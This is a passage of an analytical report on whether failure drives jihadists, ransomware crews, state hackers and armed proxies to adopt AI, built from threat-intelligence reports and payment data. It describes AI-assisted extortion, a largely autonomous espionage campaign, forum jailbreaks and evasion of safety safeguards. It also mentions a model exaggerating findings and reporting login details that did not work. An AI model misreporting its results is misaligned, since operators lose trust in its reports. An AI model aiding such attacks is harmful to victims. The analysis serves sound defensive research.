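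Distrust of AI companies might matter more to people who want to ask a chatbot something incriminating, but jihadists and the far right seem similar in this respect. Broekaert and Clarke quote an Islamic State supporter who recommends running models on one's own computer because an AI company might report a question to the authorities. If far-right users also have a political reason to avoid the big companies, they are probably more likely to run their own models. Misuse reports would then understate the far right's interest in AI.

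Some of the most violent far-right networks are accelerationist, meaning that they want to hasten the collapse of society because they think ordinary politics can't achieve their aims. This doctrine is close to strategic frustration. But accelerationists held it before chatbots existed and still do, so it can't explain why one network takes up AI this year and another doesn't. Many of these networks also have no leader who could set up an AI unit and no common budget to pay for one.

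Far-right and jihadist groups have learned from each other without cooperating. In a 2022 GNET report, Chelsea Daymon, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Emil Archambault argued that racially motivated extremists were imitating the Islamic State's use of emerging technologies. According to ISD, young jihadist supporters began to borrow the extreme right's slang and imagery around 2020 and 2021. In Horowitz's account of suicide bombing, groups needed contact with a teacher, whereas anyone, including an enemy, can study a meme on a public platform.

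Jihadist and far-right themes partly merge in the AI videos that ISD collected. Some clips show Brenton Tarrant, the far-right gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, beside Zahran Hashim, whose bombers killed 269 people in Sri Lanka at Easter 2019. ISD cites Europol's 2026 terrorism report, which found that the boundaries between terrorist ideologies and other forms of violence are increasingly blurred. An analyst who has to label each account jihadist or far-right before measuring its frustration will mislabel many of them.

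### Lone attackers

Lone attackers have no members to train and usually no rivals to outdo, so a theory of groups applies poorly to them. Their frustrations tend to be personal. The Soufan Center cites the 19-year-old who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after conversations with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. He said he wanted revenge for a massacre that British troops committed in India in 1919, a century-old grievance rather than a recent setback.

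In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot but did find ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. He may have used ChatGPT out of frustration, or simply because he had questions and the chatbot was free, and the logs aren't enough to tell which.

Reports of plotters using AI rose sharply in 2025, but ordinary chatbot use was rising too. Suppose police arrest 20 plotters a year, and plotters use chatbots at the same rate as other people their age. If that rate goes from 20% to 70%, the number of plotters with chatbot logs would rise from 4 to 14, even if plotters were no more desperate or inventive than before.

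## AI use by criminal groups

Criminal groups should offer the easiest test of whether failure drives investment in AI, because outsiders can partly measure what they earn. For ransomware crews, which lock or steal data and demand payment, researchers can estimate the aspiration gap from payment figures.

Prestige matters to criminal groups, though less than it does to armed movements. Many crews rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom, so a crew with a feared name finds partners more easily. Such a crew might gain from advertising AI tools even if they added little to its attacks. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), some lone attackers want status as well as money.

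### What ransomware crews earn

Nobody has a full count of ransoms, and the companies that publish estimates all sell products or services to victims or investigators. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, adds up payments to digital wallets it has linked to criminals. According to the SANS Institute, an American security-training organisation, Chainalysis finds these wallets through ransom notes, dark web posts and firms that help victims. Coveware advises companies that criminals are extorting, and counts how many of them pay. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, so both companies benefit if executives restore their systems instead of paying. Veeam says Coveware's cases aren't a representative sample of the market.

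The table lists Coveware's yearly averages, which Veeam publishes, beside Chainalysis's figures. The Chainalysis figures come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*.

| Year | Victims who paid (Coveware) | Fall from the year before | Victims who paid (Chainalysis) | Total paid (Chainalysis) |
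|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77.25% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 69.75% | 7.5 points | – | – |
| 2021 | 49.25% | 20.5 points | – | About $983 million |
| 2022 | 40.5% | 8.75 points | 78.9% | $567 million |
| 2023 | 37.25% | 3.25 points | 72.2% | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 30.25% | 7 points | 63.8% | $813 million, later $892 million |
| 2025 | 24% | 6.25 points | 28.8% | $820 million so far |

Chainalysis raises its ransomware totals for past years as it finds more payments. The 8% drop in the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* comes from comparing the first count for 2025 with a 2024 count that had been updated for a year. The first counts for the two years were about the same, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. But criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, so they earned about a third less per claimed attack.

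The payment rates differ widely. For 2022 Chainalysis's rate is almost twice Coveware's, and it then falls by more than half in a single year, while Coveware's declines slowly. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, finds no decline. In that survey, 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid, about the average for the past four years. Part of the difference comes from who counts as a victim. Coveware includes companies whose attackers only stole data, and just 15% of those paid in the second quarter of 2026. If criminal groups move from encrypting data to stealing it, Coveware's rate will fall even if no type of victim becomes less likely to pay.

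Judging by Sophos's figures, ransomware groups had no reason to be frustrated. Coveware's series is more useful for timing because it covers the most years and is published quarterly. Its payment rate was 23% in the first quarter of 2026 and a record low of 19% in the second. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter and attributes it to normal variation.

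### What crews did when fewer victims paid

The third column of the table is the average crew's aspiration gap, if a crew judges itself only by its own previous year. The gap was by far the widest in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and more than two-thirds of the fall between 2019 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2022. Total income also dropped by about 42% in 2022. Under the frustration view, crews should have experimented urgently with the new chatbots in 2023. Criminals discussed the chatbots a lot on forums, but there was little sign of useful results, and crews still collected a record $1.1 billion.

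Crews innovated as payment rates fell. Around 2020 and 2021 they began to steal data as well as lock it, so that victims with good backups still had a reason to pay. The CL0P crew stopped locking data altogether. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how CL0P buys a secret flaw in widely used business software, steals data from as many of the software's customers as possible, and extorts each of them. In the first campaign, in early 2021, about a quarter of the victims paid, and CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

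More recent innovations have relied on people. Silent Ransom Group, which targets law firms, phones staff while posing as technical support and has sent impostors into offices to access computers. The threat to publish clients' secrets brought in a few very large payments, which helped raise the average payment in Coveware's cases by 176% in one quarter, to $1.88 million, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15%, and then 25%, of a future ransom for access to the broadcaster's network, Veeam reports.

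This looks like problem-driven search. Victims had learned to restore locked systems and defenders had hardened remote access, so crews looked for a nearby alternative and found that they could deceive employees instead. AI could help with this, and Veeam notes that criminals have already cloned an executive's voice to obtain a fraudulent transfer. But Coveware credits Silent Ransom's success to callers and impostors. Frustration may therefore predict innovation quite well but AI investment poorly, since AI is only one of the things a frustrated crew can try.

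Some groups did little to look for new methods. In late 2025 CL0P ran the same kind of campaign for the fifth time, although Coveware argues that such campaigns no longer work as well as they did. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes Akira as a high-volume group that makes modest demands of medium-sized companies and gets paid more often than most. Akira may not have been frustrated at all, which an industry-wide average payment rate would hide.

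Other crews lost people and equipment to police raids. TechTarget reports that Chainalysis thinks police action played a critical part in the decline in ransom payments in the second half of 2024. After the raids, many criminals regrouped in small independent operations, often with badly made software whose damage victims could undo without paying. Failure may have made these people more inventive, but it also left them with less to invest in AI.

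### Newcomers who gain skill and old hands who gain speed

AI companies' reports on criminals mostly describe individuals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) is the most detailed. The table lists its main cases of crime for profit, excluding North Korea's fake job applicants because they work for a government.

| Who | What they used Claude for | Scale or result |
|---|---|---|
| An extortionist | Breaking into networks, sorting stolen files, setting ransoms | At least 17 organisations in about a month; demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
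| A ransomware seller based in Britain | Writing nearly all of the software | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| A Russian-speaking programmer | Writing malicious software faster | Samples in circulation within two hours |
| The Spanish-speaking owner of a stolen-card shop | Maintaining a system that checks cards | An invitation-only service |
| The makers of a romance-scam chatbot | Writing warm, fluent messages to victims | Over 10,000 users a month |

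The ransomware seller is the clearest beginner. Anthropic says this person couldn't write or repair the main parts of the product without Claude, yet was advertising it to other criminals by January 2025. The Russian-speaking programmer already knew Windows very well and used the model to save time. The extortionist is harder to classify because Anthropic stresses that this person did the work of a team alone, but they also gave the model written instructions about preferred methods, which a complete beginner would not have had.

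Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts and the seller's account, and built new detection tools. It doesn't report that any victim paid the extortionist or that the seller found many buyers. The extortionist stole data from 17 victims, including hospitals, emergency services and churches, but didn't lock it. At the 15% payment rate that Coveware later recorded for thefts of this kind, two or three of them would have paid. That might be a poor month's income for a gang that pays salaries, but it could be an excellent one for a single person with an AI subscription.

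Newcomers to ransomware have no past results to fall short of, so frustration with existing methods can't explain why they use AI. That explanation can apply only to established crews. Newcomers may have been failing at something else, such as an ordinary job, but we can't tell from ransomware figures.

FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024, fits the prestige view better than any of Anthropic's cases. The security company Check Point reported in January 2025 that the group had listed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other gang that month, and that its apparently inexperienced members had probably used AI to write their software. It sometimes demanded as little as $10,000, and much of the data it published seemed to come from older leaks. Reusing old leaks to lengthen a list of victims is a way of seeking attention. But FunkSec was also new, cheap to run and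 unskilled, so the technology view explains the case almost as well.

The 2026 cases suggest that AI is reaching better-equipped criminals. The software flaw that Google's researchers believe criminals found with AI is the kind CL0P used to buy for a few hundred thousand dollars. JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in which a language model did all the work, followed in July. A crew whose returns no longer justify buying flaws has a good reason to invest in finding them with AI. Neither case includes evidence of the criminals' earlier earnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were struggling or rich.

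If AI lets more people attack alone, the share of attacks by individuals should rise. One-person and very small operations rose from 13% of Coveware's cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second, and Veeam wrote that such attacks "continue to rise". Their share fell to 6% in the third quarter. Other newcomers may have replaced them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims that quarter and more active groups than before. The ten biggest gangs accounted for less than half of the activity, according to Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*. The victim count depends partly on gangs' own claims, which can be far from true, as FunkSec's were.

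Specialist hackers break into companies and sell the access to others. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ cited by The Record. Chainalysis attributes the drop partly to AI and partly to a glut of stolen passwords. People who can buy access this cheaply don't need a chatbot to explain how to break in.

Newcomers can also make the industry look more frustrated than it is. Suppose that established crews attack 100 companies and 30 pay. Then cheap AI tools attract beginners, who attack another 50 companies, of which only five pay. The payment rate drops from 30% to 23%, although every established crew earns the same as before. AI helped cause this fall, but an analyst who saw payment rates falling as AI use rose might conclude that failure had driven criminals to AI.

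### What criminals say to each other

Criminals also discuss AI on their own forums, where researchers can observe people no company has caught. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground sites. They picked out 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between ChatGPT's release and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and closely read about 3,200. They later extended the study to July 2026.

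Researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little effect from it. Beginners still preferred ready-made programs, and struggled with AI coding tools because they couldn't recognise or fix the tools' mistakes. The tools did save time for people who could already program. Products sold as unrestricted "dark" AI attracted many people asking for free access, but the researchers found no good evidence that these products helped anyone learn to hack or build a working tool. The makers of one product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

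The mainstream companies' safeguards seem to have helped. By late 2024, forum members were complaining that ways around them rarely worked for more than a week. The researchers describe their paper as a critical one and dislike the industry's talk of catastrophic AI, so their praise for the safeguards is more convincing than it would be from the companies.

Members of criminal forums began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026. Legitimate programmers did the same at about the same time, after Anthropic had released better models. Ransomware payment rates had reached a record low of 20% in the previous quarter, which could explain the change if it had happened only among criminals. Since legitimate programmers made the same change, the simplest explanation for the timing is that the tools had become good enough.

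The forums do contain one good case of frustration. Some members make money by filling websites with cheap articles, pushing them up Google's rankings and collecting advertising revenue. From 2024 many complained that their income was falling, as people asked chatbots instead of searching and Google put AI summaries above its results. They responded by using language models to produce far more pages, hoping that volume would make up for earning less on each one. As the theory predicts, they applied AI to the task that was going badly. But AI had both damaged the business and offered the cheapest way to keep it going, so this case can't show that failure alone would have led them to use AI.

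People who run romance scams and sell fake sexual chats faced a similar problem when some of their customers moved to AI companions and others grew suspicious of automated messages. Some scammers used AI to handle more victims at once, while others decided that real human conversation had become more valuable and charged more for it. The same loss pushed some towards AI and others away from it, depending on how they explained it.

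AI doesn't seem to have made many forum members richer. Since January 2026 they have often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't sell it, and some mention doing low-paid manual work to top up their income from fraud. The researchers call the gain from AI coding a new baseline. If they are right, criminals might have to adopt AI just to keep up with rivals, and slow adoption would cause disappointment as well as result from contentment.

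A poll published in October 2026 appears to contradict all this, but it set a much lower bar than the forum study, which examined whether AI had changed the business. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reports that 84% of the ransomware victims surveyed by Semperis, a security company, said the criminals had used AI. Semperis questioned 1,200 IT and security staff in nine countries. Victims can't see which tools their attackers used, so many of these answers must be guesses, and Semperis gains from alarming answers because it sells defences. An attacker who used a chatbot only to polish one email would also count towards the 84%, and that could well be true of most attacks.

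The forum study covers only sites that anyone can join, while serious ransomware crews meet in private. Hughes and colleagues say that their data can't show what closed groups do, but they argue that a real breakthrough would soon have produced a market in tools and tutorials on the open forums. That seems right for simple techniques that many people want, but less so for a working method that a crew would rather keep to itself.

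### Fraud and scam compounds

Fraud depends on talking to people, and language models are very good at that. The scam compounds of South-East Asia are the largest organised fraud operations. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Many of these people answered job advertisements and then weren't allowed to leave. The bosses pay little or nothing for labour, which ought to give them less reason to replace it with software.

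Workers in scam compounds often can't write fluently to victims in English, Japanese or Korean, and AI makes up for this. The romance-scam chatbot in Anthropic's report wrote replies for scammers targeting people in the United States, Japan and Korea, and offered Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. Its channels were mostly in Chinese, which suggests Chinese-speaking operators, though Anthropic doesn't say that the chatbot's users worked in compounds. OpenAI's case of workers at a Cambodian scam centre is stronger evidence that compounds use chatbots.

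On the five-step scale, a scammer who pays for such a bot barely rises above casual use, while the people who built it are at step 4 because they have a purpose-built tool. Most scammers need little money or skill because a few specialists supply them. They can buy from a seller, whereas the armed groups that took up suicide bombing needed an ally to teach them. Capacity and contacts are therefore much better at predicting who makes the tools than which criminals use AI.

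Scam compounds clearly benefit from AI, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are frustrated. Even a highly profitable compound wants to reach more victims in more languages. Outsiders also have no payment rate to track, because romance scam victims rarely have a firm to record their cases, as Coveware does for ransomware. Falling income might lead a compound to invest in AI, but so might a successful year that paid for the software.

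### Failure, opportunity or capacity

The availability of AI tools best explains when criminals adopted them. Criminals' payment rates fell most sharply in 2021, but their use of AI for coding became widespread in 2026, when everyone else's did. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime also supports this explanation, describing accessibility as a large part of AI's appeal to criminals. Falling income may have made criminals more willing to use the tools once they were available, but with every industry adopting them at once, that effect would be too small to detect.

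Capacity explains who gets the most out of AI. The forum study and the case of the Russian-speaking programmer described by Anthropic suggest that skilled people gain more from it than unskilled people. The British ransomware seller is the best counterexample, and such cases may become common as models need less supervision. Hughes and colleagues found that AI was of little use to beginners up to July 2026, but the models have improved since, and people who couldn't fix an AI's code last year may not need to this year.

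Failure is most useful for explaining how criminals use AI once they have it. Owners of spam websites used it to replace lost advertising income, and a crew that can no longer afford to buy software flaws would probably use it to find them. The flat totals for 2024 and 2025 fit Sanabria's guess that criminals still earn enough from old flaws, but the one-third drop in earnings per attack might not.

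Settling the question requires comparing crews, but the necessary information is split between companies. Coveware knows roughly which crews get paid, and AI companies know which accounts they ban, but the bans are hard to match to named crews. The leaked chat logs of Silent Ransom Group offer a way around this problem, because members wrote them for each other during a period when outsiders have some idea of the group's earnings. A researcher could find the first mention of spending on AI in the logs and check whether it came after a series of victims refused to pay or after a law firm paid.

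## AI use by state-backed hackers and armed proxies

State-backed hackers and armed proxies depend on sponsors with their own aims, so they may adopt AI because the sponsor is frustrated, or for reasons unrelated to frustration.

### What a sponsor changes

The frustration view assumes that a group judges its own results, wants a new method and finds the means to adopt it. A sponsor can step in at each point. It can order a proxy to try something, in which case the motive is the sponsor's. It can also pay for engineers, or hand over a finished tool along with someone to explain it, as the Houthis apparently did with drones for al-Qaida's Yemen branch.

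In a simple model, the chance of innovation equals motive times means. A fairly content, poor proxy that scores 0.2 on each has a 0.04 chance of innovating. If defeats raise its motive to 0.8, the chance rises to 0.16. If instead its mood stays the same but a sponsor orders the innovation and pays for it, raising both figures to 0.8, the chance is 0.64. These numbers are invented, but with a committed sponsor, the proxy's own frustration could easily matter little.

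A government may also refuse to give a proxy an AI tool because it fears retaliation or because investigators could trace the tool back to it. A desperate proxy would then keep using its old methods, and an analyst who didn't know about the refusal would count the case against the frustration view. A fair test therefore needs to measure the aspiration gaps of both the proxy and the sponsor. The most informative cases are those where one is doing well and the other badly.

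### Google's comparison of four countries

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the best early comparison between countries, examined how government-backed groups had used the company's chatbot, Gemini. The groups came from China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and over a dozen other countries (Fortune, 2025).

| Country | Hacking groups using Gemini | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Research on defence organisations, phishing messages |
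| China | 20 | Reconnaissance, code, research on getting deeper into networks |
| North Korea | 9 | Research, code, job applications |
| Russia | 3 | Mostly coding |

Iran's government hackers used Gemini more heavily than any other country's, and one group, APT42, made up more than 30% of their use. Iranian influence operators accounted for about three-quarters of all use by influence groups. Google found that Gemini made government hackers more productive but gave them no new capabilities. The figures cover one company's product in its early days, so they are a starting point rather than a measure of current use.

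Isolation alone doesn't explain the ranking. It could help explain Iran's lead, because a sanctioned country has trouble hiring foreign experts and buying good software, and a chatbot supplies some of both. But Western governments have also sanctioned Russia very heavily since 2022, and Russia came last. China, which faces much lighter sanctions, had the most groups.

The size of a country's hacking programme predicts AI use a bit better. China's is usually considered the largest, which fits its 20 groups. But size doesn't explain Iran's heavier use or Russia's three groups, which are far too few for such a capable programme.

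The remaining explanation is access to other models. Google suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, and might be using Russian products or running models on their own machines. Chinese hackers can use strong domestic models, while Iranian hackers have none of that quality. Suppose Iranian hackers send 100 requests a day and 90% go to Western chatbots, while Chinese hackers send 500 and 15% do. Western companies would see 90 Iranian requests and 75 Chinese ones, and would conclude that Iranian hackers used AI more.

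Later cases support this explanation, at least for China. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who built software for planning attacks on air defences and ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions Chinese-language accounts that asked ChatGPT what else they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The Chinese law-enforcement programme that targeted Japan's prime minister also used locally run models. OpenAI called that programme "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

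Russia's low count looks less meaningful now because the espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard used Claude at every stage of its operations in 2026. The group may have changed its mind about Western models, or Google may have missed Russian hackers who preferred a competitor's chatbot. In either case, a ranking of countries by reported use is weak evidence of which government feels its methods are failing.

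### What the 2026 reports add

In February 2026, Google called language models essential tools for government-backed groups, which used them to do technical research, choose targets and write phishing messages. Google had not yet seen any breakthrough. CyberScoop reported that one North Korean group consulted Gemini "multiple days a week" for technical support, and that no state group was using Gemini to automate large parts of an attack.

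In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group that had used autonomous agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. APT45, a North Korean group, was sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws, a volume the researchers thought impractical without AI. In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that both state-sponsored hackers and criminals were increasingly automating their attacks. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was claiming in the title of its latest edition that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

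Microsoft (2026), whose annual report covers July 2025 to June 2026, writes that AI has shortened the security cycle from days to minutes. That applies to defenders as much as attackers, so it doesn't help to rank governments. Across these accounts, Chinese, North Korean and criminal groups moved from asking questions to running agents within the same few months, as better agents came out, even though their fortunes differed greatly. This is what we would expect if the technology matters more than the group.

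Much of the other state use is office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* found that people running fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports and write code for managing their accounts. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence desk for religious affairs where a single office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once needed many teams of analysts. A local state security bureau went further and wrote an internal manual on using AI, which puts it at step 3 of the five-step scale.

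Similarly, two surveillance units in Iran's security services, which shared neither staff nor code, each used Claude to improve their access to the same government case-management system. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Nothing suggests that either unit thought it was failing. A clumsy database is the kind of problem that can prompt problem-driven search, but it falls far short of strategic frustration, and many ordinary offices adopted AI for the same reason.

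Midnight Blizzard's case is closer to what the theory describes. Defenders keep learning to recognise spies' tools, which forces spies to replace them. The group used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its tools and to rework the ones that had been caught. Its targets included more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and it was particularly interested in drone technology. The group invested in AI to overcome a specific obstacle. But every spy agency constantly faces that obstacle, so it can explain what the group automated better than why it did so in 2026.

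### A Chinese espionage campaign that ran mostly by itself

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world and steal information. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September and later attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

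The campaign became famous for how it divided work between AI and people. Anthropic estimated, as MSSP Alert reported, that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decision points per target. That comes to between 120 and 180 human decisions across 30 targets. The campaign is at step 5 on the five-step scale because it would have stopped without the model.

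Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings and reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence they could test. That complaint is somewhat weaker now, because Anthropic says it has since found the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, including a lone activist and several criminals.

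The frustration view does not explain this case well, because Chinese espionage was highly successful at the time. In December 2024 the White House said that a Chinese operation known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies, one of the most damaging intelligence losses in years. The Chinese government therefore had little reason to think its methods were failing. It had money, skilled people and many targets, and AI let it attack more of those targets at once.

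The unnamed group may have been an exception, a unit that had fallen behind its peers and wanted to catch up. Outsiders don't know the group's record, so this can't be ruled out. But it is a weak defense of the theory, because every successful country has some below-average unit, and the same explanation could be given for any unnamed group.

A well-funded state group was first, in 2025, and poorer actors followed within about ten months, once free tools reproduced much of what it had built. This order fits the view that resources and contacts decide who innovates, though falling costs seem to have decided who came next. The short lead suggests that adoption capacity gives a shorter head start with AI than it did with suicide bombing or drones.

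### North Korea's need for money

North Korea looks like the best candidate for a state that turned to AI out of need. UN and American sanctions cut it off from most trade, and its hackers are expected to earn foreign currency as well as steal secrets, which is unusual for a state agency. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) describes North Korea as still focused on revenue and espionage. Thousands of North Koreans have applied for remote technology jobs abroad under false identities and sent their salaries home, and some turned to extortion when employers discovered them.

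Google reported in its 2025 comparison that a North Korean group had used Gemini to draft cover letters and ask about typical salaries. Later that year, in August, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were relying on Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and do the work once hired. Some apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without it. Before AI, the regime had to train such workers for years, and the number it could train limited the size of the scheme.

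AI increased North Korea's capacity by removing a bottleneck, but need explains why the country wanted more workers in the first place. That need may not amount to strategic frustration, because the country's revenue operations were succeeding. Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, a record, and the FBI blamed them for taking roughly $1.5 billion of it in a single theft from the Bybit exchange.

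North Korea could still count as permanently frustrated, because a regime paying for nuclear weapons may never have enough money to reach its aspiration level, however much its hackers steal. But the country was just as short of money in 2019, so an analyst can't use its need to predict when it will invest in the next tool.

A narrower version of the theory can be tested. American prosecutors have pursued people who help North Koreans pose as local employees, and companies have become more careful about whom they hire. If the job scheme is getting harder, the theory predicts that North Korea will spend more on AI for that scheme, but not much more on AI for cryptocurrency theft, which has been going well. Researchers could check this against employers' records of suspicious applicants.

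### Armed proxies

Most discussion of AI use by Iran's armed allies is about drones, which don't necessarily use AI. A drone can fly to coordinates entered before launch or be steered by a pilot watching a screen. It uses AI when software recognises or chooses the target. Hezbollah has flown drones over Israel since 2004. Hamas used small commercial ones to drop explosives on observation posts on 7 October 2023, and a drone from the militia network that calls itself the Islamic Resistance in Iraq killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024. None of these uses is evidence of investment in AI.

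In a Russian case, Anthropic found a team of probable freelancers building a drone swarm in which an onboard model could pick targets, including people, and decide to attack without a human. The team had tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Nothing comparable is on record for Hezbollah, Hamas or the Iraqi militias.

A cell in northern Yemen may be the exception among the proxies. Anthropic banned the cell, which was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also describes. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. It test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its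 requests, and the cell had already built simulation software that would keep working after the ban.

Anthropic doesn't name the Houthis, so attributing the missile programmes to them is an inference. They control most of northern Yemen, including the capital, and it is hard to imagine anyone else running three missile programmes there. If the inference is right, the Houthis are at step 4 for weapons, further than the public evidence puts any other Iranian ally.

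The Houthis are a rising group with workshops, engineers and a patron. The Century Foundation writes that they recovered from their setbacks and redoubled their efforts to build up long-range precision weapons. They increasingly make arms in Yemen, using parts supplied by a network of contractors and smugglers and plans drawn up in Tehran and northern Yemen. In August 2026 they hit a Saudi tanker in the northern Red Sea, about 1,000 kilometres from their territory, according to Fortune (2026).

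One version of the frustration view fits. Iran, under attack itself, may have become a less reliable supplier, and the Houthis may have wanted their own engineers to fill the gap. Anthropic doesn't say when the cell began work, so nobody can check whether it started before or after Iran's troubles did. Either way, the motive in this version is worry about the sponsor, not the failure of the proxy's own methods.

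Hezbollah is a useful comparison because it had the worst year of any of these groups. In September 2024, thousands of its pagers and radios exploded, and Israel killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, ten days after the first blasts. In December, the fall of the Syrian government cut its main supply route from Iran. If failure drives investment in AI, Hezbollah should have been the first of Iran's allies to set up a serious AI programme in 2025, but none of the weapons, influence or surveillance cases in Anthropic's 2026 report comes from Lebanon.

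There are good reasons to think Hezbollah holds back from using AI, though its absence from one company's report is weak evidence of this, and it could be running models that no company can see. It has lost people and supply lines as well as confidence. After its own pagers blew up, it is also likely to be wary of foreign devices and services, especially a chatbot run by an American company.

Hamas is harder to assess. The war in Gaza killed most of its senior commanders and destroyed much of the territory it governed, so threat rigidity and lack of means both predict little investment. Sympathetic AI-made images of the war spread widely, but they aren't evidence about the group. The most widely shared one, which carried the words "All eyes on Rafah" in May 2024, came from a Malaysian Instagram user. There is even less evidence about the Iraqi militias. Their drones were largely Iranian designs,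 as one would expect if the sponsor supplies the tool.

The Houthis and Hezbollah are the closest available test of the frustration view because both are sponsored by Iran but their fortunes diverged. The Houthis, who were gaining, appear to have invested in AI, while no public evidence shows that Hezbollah, which was losing, did. This is weak evidence against the frustration view, since it comes from a single pair, the Houthi evidence concerns an unnamed cell, and Hezbollah may have invested without any public record of it.

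### The war on Iran as a before-and-after test

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a rare chance to test the theory against a severe setback with a known date. Iran-linked groups were already heavy users of AI before the war. If frustration leads groups to invest in AI, they should have used it more afterwards and put more of their own resources into it.

Anthropic's 2026 report spans the start of the war. It describes five cases linked to the Iranian state or to Iran more loosely:

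- Three state propaganda bodies planned campaigns, one of which attributed false claims about the war to American research institutes.
- One actor compiled public information on the positions of US naval forces.
- Another built profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.
- Two surveillance units monitored Iranians.
- A fifth actor wrote malicious software to spy on people inside Iran.

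Only the first two are clearly connected to the war, since these agencies were already spying on Israelis and Iranian dissidents before it. The report gives no monthly counts, so it can't show whether use rose after February, and no other company seems to have published such figures.

Even if the number of cases rose, the war might not be the cause. AP reported that Microsoft found more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier, so use was growing fast even without a war. Investigators were also bound to look harder at Iran once American ships were under threat, which creates reporting bias.

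Together these two effects could more than double reported use even if the war did not change how Iranians used AI. Suppose companies reported 40 Iran-linked cases in the six months before the war. If use doubles every year, they would report about 57 in the next six months. If closer scrutiny also means that they catch 30% of cases instead of 20%, they would report about 85.

A better test would use the same companies' reports to compare Iran with North Korea, which had no war, over the same months. This would control for the general growth in AI use but not for the extra scrutiny of Iranian groups. To address the scrutiny, a company could count how much each Iranian group it was already tracking in 2025 used AI before and after February. Companies have this information, and publishing the totals would reveal very little.

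Iran's operations at sea offer a small clue. By September 2026 its Revolutionary Guards could no longer rely on some of the systems they had used to monitor shipping. Institute for the Study of War (2026) reports that they fell back on less effective methods, such as sending out fast boats to identify vessels by eye. This fits threat rigidity, which predicts that failure leads to simpler methods. Meanwhile, an Iran-linked actor was using Claude on a related problem, finding American warships from public sources. The same war may therefore have pushed one part of the state towards AI and another towards simpler methods, because the boat crews had an immediate job to do while the Claude user had time to build something.

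War can also reduce AI use, since bombing and internet cuts make it harder to get online. Anthropic blocks Iran, so Iranian users already needed foreign phone numbers and software to hide their location. If use held steady despite these obstacles, that might be a sign of determination, but the usage figures would show no change.

### Contractors who sell AI to their funders

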